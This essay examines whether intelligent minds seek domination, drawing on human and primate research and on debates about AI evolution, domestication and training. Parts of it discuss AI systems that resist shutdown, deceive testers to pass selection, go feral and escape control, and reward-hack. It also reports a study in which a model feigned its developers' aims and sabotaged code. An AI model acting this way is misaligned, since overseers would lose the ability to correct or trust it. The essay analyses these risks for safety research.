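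Planned aggression often involves little emotion, according to *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior*, and is rarer than the reactive kind in most species. This matters for LeCun and Zador's argument. An AI without hormones or anger would probably have no reactive aggression, but planned aggression requires only a goal that harming someone would serve and the ability to make a plan and stick to it. A highly capable AI would have that ability, so its lack of primate emotions would not be much of a safeguard.

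### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested how intelligence affects cooperation. Students at the University of Warwick took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play games for money. In the main sessions, high scorers played only with high scorers and low scorers only with low scorers, usually for 45 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants how the groups were chosen, and almost nobody guessed. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part and earned about £20 each.

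The most important game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a number of points:

| Your choice | If your partner cooperates | If your partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| Defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earns a player more points than cooperating in a single round, but two players who both cooperate do much better than two who both defect. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. When a game ended, everyone got a new anonymous partner.

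The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but with experience the high scorers came to cooperate 80–90% of the time and the low scorers only about 40%. Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to lapses in carrying out a strategy. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them far more later. In two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well.

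When the researchers put high and low scorers together, the high scorers did not seem to exploit the low scorers. Cooperation rose among both, and their earnings moved closer together. This is the best evidence for the premise that more intelligent people are no more domineering than others, but the subjects were students playing for small sums, and they could not take anything from a partner by force.

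Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". The high scorers were no more likely than the low scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or made them feel good, and they punished defection at least as often. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one session of high scorers.

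Knowing about a difference in ability can also make cooperation worse. In a follow-up study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. In the prisoner's dilemma, smarter players trusted their partners less when those partners had lower scores. The researchers also used a game where two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, such as a couple choosing between two films. When the difference between the outcomes was small, the smarter players tried to force the one they preferred. An AI much more intelligent than people would presumably know it, so these results may be a better guide to how it would behave than the sessions in which players didn't know about the difference.

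### Why cooperation is not benevolence

The payoffs in the Warwick experiment show why a completely selfish player would cooperate. After each round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. Cooperating throughout earns you an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points. Defecting from the first round on earns an average of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125, which is 67 fewer.

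With a 50% chance of another round, the game lasts only two rounds on average. Cooperating then earns 96 points and defecting earns 75, so the advantage of cooperating falls to 21. Cooperating once with someone who always defects still loses a player 25 − 12 = 13 points, so cooperation is less attractive even though the players' characters haven't changed.

If one player in the longer game can disable the other and collect 50 points in every round from then on, that player earns 4 × 50 = 200 points, more than the 192 from cooperating. A longer future makes domination even more attractive. If the chance of another round rises to 90%, the average game lasts ten rounds, and domination earns 500 points, compared with 480 for cooperating. The patience that makes intelligent players good partners would lead them to take over instead, because the weaker player could no longer punish them.

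Real people often care about each other, and many would refuse the 200 points. But an observer who saw only two equals cooperating could not tell whether they cared about each other or were cooperating out of self-interest. The difference would show only once one of them no longer needed the other, and it is the difference that matters most if AI becomes much more powerful than people.

### Cooperating to kill

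War and genocide are hard cases for the cooperative reading because they depend on cooperation. Soldiers share food, follow orders and risk their lives for one another. The Holocaust required railway workers, clerks, police and soldiers to coordinate their work across a continent for years, and many of them were presumably good colleagues and neighbours to people they regarded as their own. *Honor in the Wild* describes humans as kind even to strangers, as long as they see them as members of their own cultural group.

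Violence between groups is also very old. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, about a killing at Els Trocs in Spain, treats the idea of a peaceful human past as disproved, though it notes that researchers still debate how violent hunter-gatherers were. Other apes attack in groups too. In *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021) report two attacks in Loango National Park in Gabon, in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered the gorillas and killed infants. Cooperation gives attackers this advantage in numbers, which matters because attacking an adult is normally risky. Majolo and colleagues explain that primates are therefore more likely to kill adults when they heavily outnumber the victim.

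The ability to cooperate makes a group safer for its members and can make it more dangerous to everyone else. Smooth cooperation among AI systems would not be evidence that they would treat people well. Whether they counted people as part of their group would matter much more.

Humans, at least, can change who counts as a member of their group. A modern state includes millions of strangers whose ancestors may have belonged to hostile tribes, and the low rate of killing in states shows that people can live peacefully in very large groups. However, people have had to build these groups, and the groups sometimes collapse.

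### People without empathy

A small minority of people have psychopathic traits, which include a lack of empathy. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators*, a study of women who were violent towards their partners, notes that planned aggression is associated with such traits and with a normal ability to plan and control oneself. These people are also an existence proof that a general intelligence can work well without ordinary concern for others.

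Pinker would attribute human cruelty to human evolution. That may be right, but even without that history, an AI would lack empathy unless its training happened to produce it.

Societies can usually cope with dangerous individuals because they are few and not much more capable than the people around them. If one person in 100 would kill for money, the other 99 could still catch and imprison that person. An AI developer, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a single system, and all of them would share any flaw. A 1% chance that the system is dangerous would therefore be a 1% chance that every copy is dangerous, with no harmless majority of copies to restrain them.

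Most humans are peaceful, which still refutes the claim that generally intelligent beings always seek domination. Expecting an AI to seek power simply because it is intelligent is the mistake that LeCun, Zador and Pinker describe. Russell does not make this mistake, because his worry is about an AI's objectives.

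## Why humans restrain themselves, and whether the reasons carry over to AI

Whether human peacefulness is good news about AI depends on what causes it. People may hold back because they can reason and see that others matter too, because evolution gave them social instincts, or because anyone who tries to dominate others has to face many people of about the same strength. All three causes probably play a part, but they imply very different behaviour from an AI far more capable than people.

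### Moral concern from reflection

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another with reasons that others could accept, and "it benefits me" is not enough. So they begin to treat their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. It is then hard for them to explain why people in the next village, or animals, should count for less. Singer compares reason to an escalator because people who start reasoning can end up accepting conclusions they did not intend to reach.

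In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences are consistent and don't depend on any factual error, but they still seem irrational. If they are, then goals can be mistaken, and a better reasoner might be more likely to notice. Ignoring suffering because it is someone else's could be the same kind of mistake, which a superintelligence would see more clearly than we do.

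The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this argument, but only if intelligence is defined narrowly. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom allows that there may be moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them. But he defines intelligence as skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and a machine could have that skill without whatever else moral understanding requires. Singer's argument also begins with people who need each other's agreement, and a sufficiently powerful AI might not need human agreement.

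The human evidence is mixed. Moral arguments helped turn people against slavery, but people with psychopathic traits can reason and plan normally without caring about their victims. The more intelligent Warwick students were also no more likely than the others to give moral reasons for cooperating.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a reason why reflection might improve people but not a machine. People often want something, such as candy, without wanting to want it, and reflection helps them act on the desires they approve of. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) argues that people mostly approve of the desires that would impress their friends and heroes. A machine that did not care about impressing anyone would have only its ordinary goals, and reflection would just help it pursue them more effectively. If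 he is right, reflection makes people kinder only because they already have certain social instincts.

If reflection produces concern by itself, AI should become safer as it becomes more capable, even if nobody designs it to be kind. This is the most optimistic of the three predictions and has the least evidence.

### Approval Reward

Byrnes calls the most important of these instincts Approval Reward. His account starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. He thinks the brain has a built-in reward function that makes pain bad, eating when hungry good, and dozens of other things good or bad. Approval Reward is one part of it.

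It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If you are talking to Zoe, you feel good when she seems happy and bad when she seems unhappy, so you come to want her to like you and what you are doing. Friends and people you admire have the most influence.

Approval Reward also works when nobody is watching, because imagining Zoe's reaction produces some of the same feeling. Someone who finds a wallet in an empty street may feel a little pride at the thought of returning it and a little shame at the thought of keeping it. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

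The reward depends on thoughts and plans as well as actions, because your brain's reward function has access to what you are thinking, even though your friends do not. A desire that your friends would despise can feel bad even if you never act on it. This gives people a reason to want to be honest, and not just to look honest.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want its owner to notice it following rules, which is different from wanting to follow them. Suppose the robot has 100 chances to break a rule and its owner watches 30 of them. It earns 5 points each time the owner sees it obey and 1 point each time it breaks a rule unseen. Always obeying earns 30 × 5 = 150 points, while obeying only when watched earns 150 + 70 = 220. If the robot also lost 2 points to imagined disapproval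 each time it broke a rule, obeying only when watched would earn 220 − 140 = 80, so it would do better to always obey.

Whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build it. Large language models learn largely by imitating human writing and already behave somewhat as if they had it, though researchers disagree about whether this would last in more powerful models. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he expects AGI to come from more brain-like agents trained by reinforcement learning, rather than from language models. These agents would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function.

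Programmers don't know how to build Approval Reward into an AI. Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature respond only to outward behaviour, and scientists have not worked out the details of the human version. Even if they had, an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, in a human society, so the same mechanism might have different effects. Competition might also lead developers to leave it out. Byrnes thinks no way of adding Approval Reward to an idealised agent that maximises some measure of outcomes would produce the effects it has in humans.

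Approval Reward is a hypothesis. Byrnes thinks it comes from a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, but nobody has identified them yet. The hypothesis is also better at explaining how norms persist than how they begin. Someone who has never seen a liar punished has no reason to expect that punishing one will win approval, so something else, perhaps anger at being harmed, has to motivate the first punishments.

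Culture might also explain more than instinct does. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that cultural evolution fits the evidence better than the standard view that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules. This need not conflict with Approval Reward, since people could be born with a liking for approval and learn everything else. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as rewards and punishments since early in human history, and so helped to pass on norms. An AI might learn the same norms from human culture, but it would still need a reason to care about them.

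If Byrnes is right, an AI's restraint would depend on whether it had this drive and whose approval it wanted, not on how capable it was. Thirteen-year-olds often copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore the middle-aged. Similarly, an AI that cared mainly about the approval of other AIs would treat people only as well as those AIs expected.

### Hinton's mother and infant

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also suggested giving AI a social instinct. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution gave mothers instincts that make a baby's crying very hard to ignore, and Hinton wants developers to build something similar into AI.

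Adults' care for newborn babies is an existence proof that the needs of a nearly helpless being can govern much of what a far more capable one does. It also counts against the idea that only equals are safe with each other, because a newborn cannot threaten or bargain with anyone.

But a baby controls very little. It can wake its mother at night, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and who looks after it, and she will overrule it for its own good. People who lived under an AI that cared for them this way might be safe and comfortable, but they would have lost control of their future.

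Maternal care is usually strongest towards a mother's own children, and can come at the expense of other people's. In many mammals, including humans, mothers sometimes abandon or kill their young, especially when food is short. Children are also extremely dependent for only a few years, whereas people might depend on a superintelligence forever.

The most important difference between a mother and an AI is that maternal instinct evolved because mothers who cared for their babies left more descendants. People aren't an AI's offspring, so developers would have to create the instinct deliberately, and they don't know how. Hinton's example of a mother and her baby shows that such an instinct can exist in a brain, but not that anyone can build it into a machine.

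### People of equal strength

The third explanation is that people restrain each other. Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist at the University of Southern California, developed it from studies of foragers, who live by hunting and gathering. Their bands often have no strong leaders. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that this is because the followers dominate their leaders, whereas anthropologists used to think that foragers had no desire for hierarchy.

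In *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, Boehm describes foragers as no less inclined to hierarchy than people who live under chiefs or kings. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all have hierarchies and form coalitions, so their common ancestor with humans probably did too. Humans took coalitions much further, until a whole band could unite against a bully. Spears let a weaker man kill a stronger one from a distance, and language let victims tell others about bullying that nobody else had seen.

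A band may begin by criticising or ostracising a man who tries to dominate others, but some go as far as killing him. Boehm collects reports that the !Kung of southern Africa execute "extremely aggressive men" and that the Hadza of East Africa may kill a domineering man by stealth. In South America, the Yaruro killed a chief for making his own deals with outsiders. A community can kill a would-be ruler fairly safely because he has no bodyguards or police. Killing him is much riskier where clans avenge their members, unless his own clan does it.

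Boehm's emphasis on weapons may be wrong. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* points out that groups of wolves, lions and chimpanzees can kill an adult of their own species at little risk to themselves. Language may have mattered more, because it let people plan an attack together. People could not easily organise in this way against an AI system much better than they were at persuasion and planning.

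*Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* argues that forager men treated each other as equals because each could deter the others. But in the same societies, women's position ranged from near equality to severe subordination, and men fought outsiders in long cycles of revenge that sometimes included torture. We would expect this pattern if much of the men's restraint toward each other came from the balance of power. It also suggests that a balance of power among several AIs might protect them from each other without protecting us.

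The balance of power may even have produced the social instincts. According to *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Boehm thinks that once bullied men could band together and kill the strongest member of their group, they could kill anyone. In his view, this made selfishness dangerous, so people who followed norms were more likely to survive, and over many generations this favoured moral feelings. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham, who supports the hypothesis but admits that nobody can measure how often such killings happened or how strongly they affected evolution. Some anthropologists also doubt that early foragers were as equal as Boehm believes.

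If he is right about the history, humans became kind because they were vulnerable, and a person can remain kind after gaining power. An AI that never had to fear a coalition would not have become kind this way.

### Leaders whose followers cannot object

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when people gain power over others. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three followers, who were in the same room but did not know which leader controlled their pay.

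The leaders chose how to divide real money. They could keep the default payments, or give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20. They could also take 50 extra points for themselves, which cost their followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, taking 150 points at a total cost to their followers of 180. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how likely leaders were to choose an option that enriched them at the group's expense:

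| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second experiment tested whether leaders would break a norm they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% chose the selfish option. The leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. Some got two more followers in the second stage and the more profitable selfish option in the third. The rest had one follower and three options throughout.

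The researchers excluded the few leaders who had endorsed the selfish option. In the second and third stages, 44 of the 94 remaining leaders with little power (47%) never took a selfish option, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power (19%). Leaders who scored higher for honesty in a personality test made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

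The experiment partly supports LeCun and Zador's point about testosterone, because power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone. But power also made leaders with low testosterone more selfish, so an AI's lack of hormones would not guarantee that it could handle power well.

The experiments changed other things along with power. Leaders with four options could gain three times as much from selfishness, so they also faced more temptation. Leaders with three followers gained no more by taking 50 points than leaders with one, but each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, which may have made the taking easier to justify. The participants were also students playing for modest sums. Still, nobody could punish the leaders, and nearly half of those with little power kept to the norm anyway. Something other than fear of punishment was restraining them, but for many people it was too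 weak to withstand more power and temptation.

In a later experiment, researchers told half of the 206 participants that they would be the boss in a group task. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, which describes the experiment, attributes the corrupting effect of power to narcissism. An AI might have no narcissism for power to inflate, but it might also lack the reluctance that the Swiss leaders had to overcome.

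History contains much worse examples. In 1835 about 900 Māori, many with guns, sailed to the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. The Moriori who lived there had the same Polynesian ancestors, and their customs forbade killing. They outnumbered the invaders but had no guns, and they decided not to fight. The invaders killed many of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862, killing, forced labour and imported diseases had reduced the Moriori from well over a thousand people to about 100.

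The invaders came from communities with their own rules and loyalties, and nothing suggests that they lacked ordinary social instincts or were more intelligent than the Moriori. Their conquest shows that intelligence and normal social instincts are not always enough to restrain people who have much more power than their victims. A single conquest does not show how often the strong attack the weak, and many powerful countries leave weaker neighbours alone.

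### One person, a million copies

A thought experiment can separate the three explanations. Imagine a million copies of the mind of an ordinary, decent schoolteacher, each running at 100 times normal speed, with nobody able to punish them or switch them off. In a year the copies would do 100 million years of human work. If a person took ten seconds to answer a copy's question, the copy would experience a wait of about 17 minutes.

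| Explanation of restraint | Prediction for the copies | Prediction for an AI without human instincts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | They stay restrained and may become kinder | It becomes restrained as its reasoning improves |
| Social instincts | They stay restrained at first, and later behaviour depends on what they come to admire | It has no such restraint unless people build it in |
| Rough equality of power | They restrain each other but not how they treat everyone else | It is restrained only by those who can resist it |

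Only the first explanation predicts that restraint will last. The copies would have far more time than any philosopher to think, but also to invent excuses.

Social instincts would probably protect people for a while. The teacher would still remember her family and pupils, and would feel ashamed to harm them. But the copies would spend nearly all their time together, so they would increasingly look to each other for approval. Byrnes notes that Approval Reward does nothing in particular to stop people's desires from changing. In ordinary life this is mostly healthy, because people change along with their friends and neighbours. The copies' attitudes, however, could move far from everyone else's.

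The speed of the copies would make this happen sooner. Suppose they have a 1% chance of turning against ordinary people in each decade they experience. At 100 times normal speed, they experience 100 decades in ten calendar years. The chance that they don't turn in that time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks small over part of a human lifetime could become large within a few years.

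If the third explanation is right, the copies would stop restraining themselves towards outsiders as soon as they understood their position. This seems too pessimistic, because many of the Swiss leaders behaved well when nobody could punish them. The teacher would most likely behave well at first and become less reliable over time, and few people would want to bet humanity's survival on her.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggests that human values may fail, as machine-learning systems can, in situations unlike those that shaped them. Evolution and culture shaped human values in a world where people had limited power and change was slow enough for others to notice mistakes and respond. We therefore have little evidence about how even a decent person would act with vast power and new technology. If Dai is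 right, making an AI as trustworthy as a decent person would not be enough to ensure safety.

### Fellow citizens and farm animals

The same person may return a lost wallet in the morning and eat a factory-farmed chicken in the evening. Supporters of the cooperative and dominance readings can each cite one of these acts, and both would be describing the same psychology correctly.

Each explanation can account for part of the difference. The wallet's owner belongs to a society with police and courts, while a chicken can't retaliate or form a coalition. Most people's friends would disapprove of theft but not of eating chicken. Reflection persuades some people to give up meat, as Singer hoped, but most people who hear the arguments keep eating it.

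People protect babies and severely disabled people who could never fight back, and they spend money on pets, so power alone does not explain whom people protect. This suggests that instincts and norms can protect the powerless if people see them as part of their community or feel attached to them. Neither condition depends on how intelligent the stronger party is. A superintelligence with the same psychology could treat other AIs well and still treat people the way people treat chickens.

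## Evolved, domesticated and trained minds

Every animal discussed so far, humans included, got its motives from evolution, whereas an AI system gets whatever motives it has from training. Engineers adjust a language model until it predicts human writing well, then adjust it further by rewarding the answers and actions they prefer, and a company decides which version to release. If motives depend on how a mind came about, AI may not belong in the same reference class as people or chimpanzees. LeCun and Zador rely on this difference when they argue that AI has no reason to seek dominance because it did not evolve, though one reply is that AI is evolving too.

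### Whether competition makes AI evolve

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this reply in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes or even living things. Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems.

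Natural selection usually favours creatures that look after themselves. Altruism evolves mainly where it helps relatives or where others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking, so he expects the most selfish and ruthless systems to spread.

They could also spread quickly. Suppose 1% of the copies of an AI resist shutdown, and these copies leave 10% more descendants per generation than the rest. The ratio of resisters to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so resisters are in the majority after 49 generations. This would take more than 1,200 years at 25 years per generation, as in humans, but only seven weeks at one generation a day.

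Now suppose developers look for resistance and delete some of the copies that show it, so that resisters leave 10% fewer descendants than the rest. After 49 generations, only about one copy in 17,000 resists. Both populations meet Lewontin's conditions, but they end up with opposite traits because survival depends on different things in each.

### Selection for docility

This is the main point of *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider those conditions a bare minimum. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases, variation comes in small steps, and each individual inherits its traits from only one or two parents. AI developers, however, borrow ideas from many rival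 systems at once and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, they can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose which systems to keep.

Dogs also evolved under selection, but people did much of the selecting. Breeders of many kinds of dog wanted meek, obedient animals, and they killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The resulting dogs were close to the opposite of selfish. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself with small variations.

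Hendrycks answers this objection in an appendix, saying that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't matter for Lewontin's conditions. But Hendrycks also predicts selfishness from selection, and that prediction holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the outcome. Boudry and Friederich seem to have found a gap in his argument.

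Domestication does not make an animal or a machine safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Such systems would be domesticated in the technical sense because people would control their reproduction. Whether domestication produces safe systems depends on which traits the breeders want and whether they can tell which systems have them.

The second condition is difficult to meet if an AI understands how its developers are testing it, because a selfish system might behave well to pass. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument may be circular, since the system would need to be selfish already to have a motive to deceive anyone. They add that natural selection would be responsible for the selfishness only if the trait built up gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

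The charge of circularity succeeds against Hendrycks but not against Russell. An AI that wanted only to fetch coffee would have a reason to hide that goal from anyone likely to change it, since a changed AI would fetch less coffee. This is an example of instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave out of their paper. They have therefore ruled out one way AI could become dangerous, and they acknowledge that this would be little consolation if the same catastrophe happened another way.

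Boudry and Friederich concede that blind selection could take over if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that the result could be a grave danger. Such systems would be feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent feral systems might instead plan their own development, so selection would not be blind. But they would plan by their own criteria, which need not include being useful or harmless to people.

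### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote a standard work on the major transitions in the history of life. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

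Ecosystem evolution already happens inside computers. In the program Tierra, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites have evolved there, followed by parasites of the parasites. In his response *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Quillette also published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry stresses that such experiments stay inside closed systems.

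The two sides disagree about a newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a program from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on coding problems. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans chose the coding tests, and success on those tests largely determines which programs have descendants. On that description, this highly automated system is still a breeding programme.

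A stronger objection is that people select AI for different traits than they bred into livestock and crops. Farmers selected cows for milk and beet for sugar, traits that don't help either organism escape human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence will make it more able and more likely to deceive people.

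Boudry points to chess computers, which have improved until no human can beat them and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program gets better only at chess. Companies want a general AI to have abilities such as persuading people, writing software and understanding an organisation, all of which would help it get round its owners. The chess example supports Boudry's claim that ability does not create a wish to escape, but it doesn't show that a general AI with such a wish would remain equally easy to control. Boudry's argument is therefore stronger than that of Müller and colleagues on whether AI would try to escape, but weaker on whether it could.

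Control over reproduction may also be weaker for AI than for cattle. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then anyone can copy and modify the model. Companies may select for docility while other people select for addictiveness or for skill at attacking computers. Boudry compares this to the medieval breeding of dogs and crops, in which thousands of people made their own choices. He thinks so many different preferences make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. That is plausible, but a single selfish lineage that copied itself efficiently might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

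### If AI went feral

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to control a feral AI would favour the copies best at evading control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a clean-up deletes 99% of a million copies, and the remaining 10,000 survived because they share an inherited trait. If they multiply back to a million, the same clean-up may delete almost none of them. The copies would not have to be very intelligent, since even rabies, a simple virus, manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

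Boudry thinks self-replicating agents are likely to be released eventually, by accident or malice, and he supports a ban on them. He does not expect a release to end the world. Computer viruses and the defences against them have evolved together for decades, and neither side has won for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey.

The example of parasites is reassuring only if feral AI would need us. A parasite that kills every host dies too, but an AI with its own power stations and factories would survive without us. Boudry admits in a footnote that humans, who drove several large mammals to extinction, are an exception to his rule. He replies that those mammals had no intelligent allies, whereas we would have domesticated AI to fight feral AI. Human safety then also depends on the domesticated systems staying loyal and being strong enough to defeat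 the feral ones.

A reader of his essay adds a more hopeful point about dogs. Unlike wolves, feral dogs descend from animals that people bred for tameness, and many keep traits from that past even after generations of breeding freely. Feral AI would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it. How long those traits lasted would depend on whether they helped the AI multiply and how fast the generations passed.

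In July 2026, PNAS published *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer Boudry's earlier short comment in the journal. They argue that testers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

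Dog breeding and AI training differ in how much damage a rare failure can do. By the 3/*n* formula, a system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 0.3%, so it could still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. A dog breeder can tolerate a few bad dogs because each bites one person at a time, but even one failure that let an AI escape and copy itself would be unacceptable.

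Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can do harm too. He blames opposition to nuclear energy for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. His examples are a reason to weigh harms against benefits in general. They bear less on the one measure both sides support, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because it would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. Enforcing the ban would still require a way to recognise such agents, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that nobody has yet turned the line between breeding and ecosystem into something regulators can measure.

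### Imitation and search

The dispute about evolution does not settle what training does to a system's goals. Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. In his view, an animal has a bundle of drives that it keeps in every situation, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to survive, while a program has a narrow target for a particular task, and a language model with no task does nothing. He also denies that a language model can deceive in the biological sense, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

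Steven Byrnes, who proposed the Approval Reward hypothesis, makes a different distinction. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), he asks how any AI manages to do impressive things, since random actions would never start a company or produce a scientific theory. He thinks that, in practice, the AI must be imitating skilled humans or searching for actions that will bring about a particular result.

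The two methods can produce very different behaviour on the same task. Suppose an AI has to raise a school's test scores, and it has records of 1,000 teachers who tried. Of these, 990 taught harder and gained 5 points, while 10 changed their pupils' answers and gained 30. An AI that imitates each approach as often as the teachers used it cheats 1% of the time. An AI that searches for the highest score cheats every time, unless its designers also penalise cheating. Even then, it may learn to avoid only the cheating that somebody would notice.

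Byrnes argues that AI systems that imitate people are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, so their good behaviour is unsurprising and is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Even a kind objective becomes dangerous when a system searches for whatever actions achieve it. If the objective is to make a person happy, for example, forcibly drugging that person may score well. Human social instincts counteract this tendency, but a machine would not have them by default.

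Byrnes expects developers to move from imitation to search, because he thinks imitation cannot get far beyond what humans already know. He imagines millions of language models left in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Over a similar stretch of time, humans invented writing, science and industry without anyone supplying examples. He thinks current language models could not do the same, because they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep based on the results those ideas achieved. As the models selected ideas this way over the centuries, the influence of the original human examples would fade.

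The first commenter on the essay objects that current models already mix the two methods. Developers train them by imitation and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The mixture might produce agents that pursue goals effectively but still have roughly human goals, because they began as imitators of humans. In a footnote, Byrnes cites three 2025 papers that play down what reinforcement learning adds to the models' abilities, but the commenter doubts this evidence will stay relevant for long as developers expand this kind of training.

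A mixture could go wrong if reward training amplifies rare cheating. Suppose the imitator that cheats 1% of the time goes through reward training, and each round doubles its ratio of cheating to honest teaching because cheating scores better. The ratio starts at 1 to 99. After seven rounds it is 128 to 99, and the system cheats 56% of the time. If the graders catch most of the cheating, the ratio falls instead. Human restraint can therefore survive reward training, but only if the rewards don't favor cheating.

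Anthropic researchers taught a language model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared.

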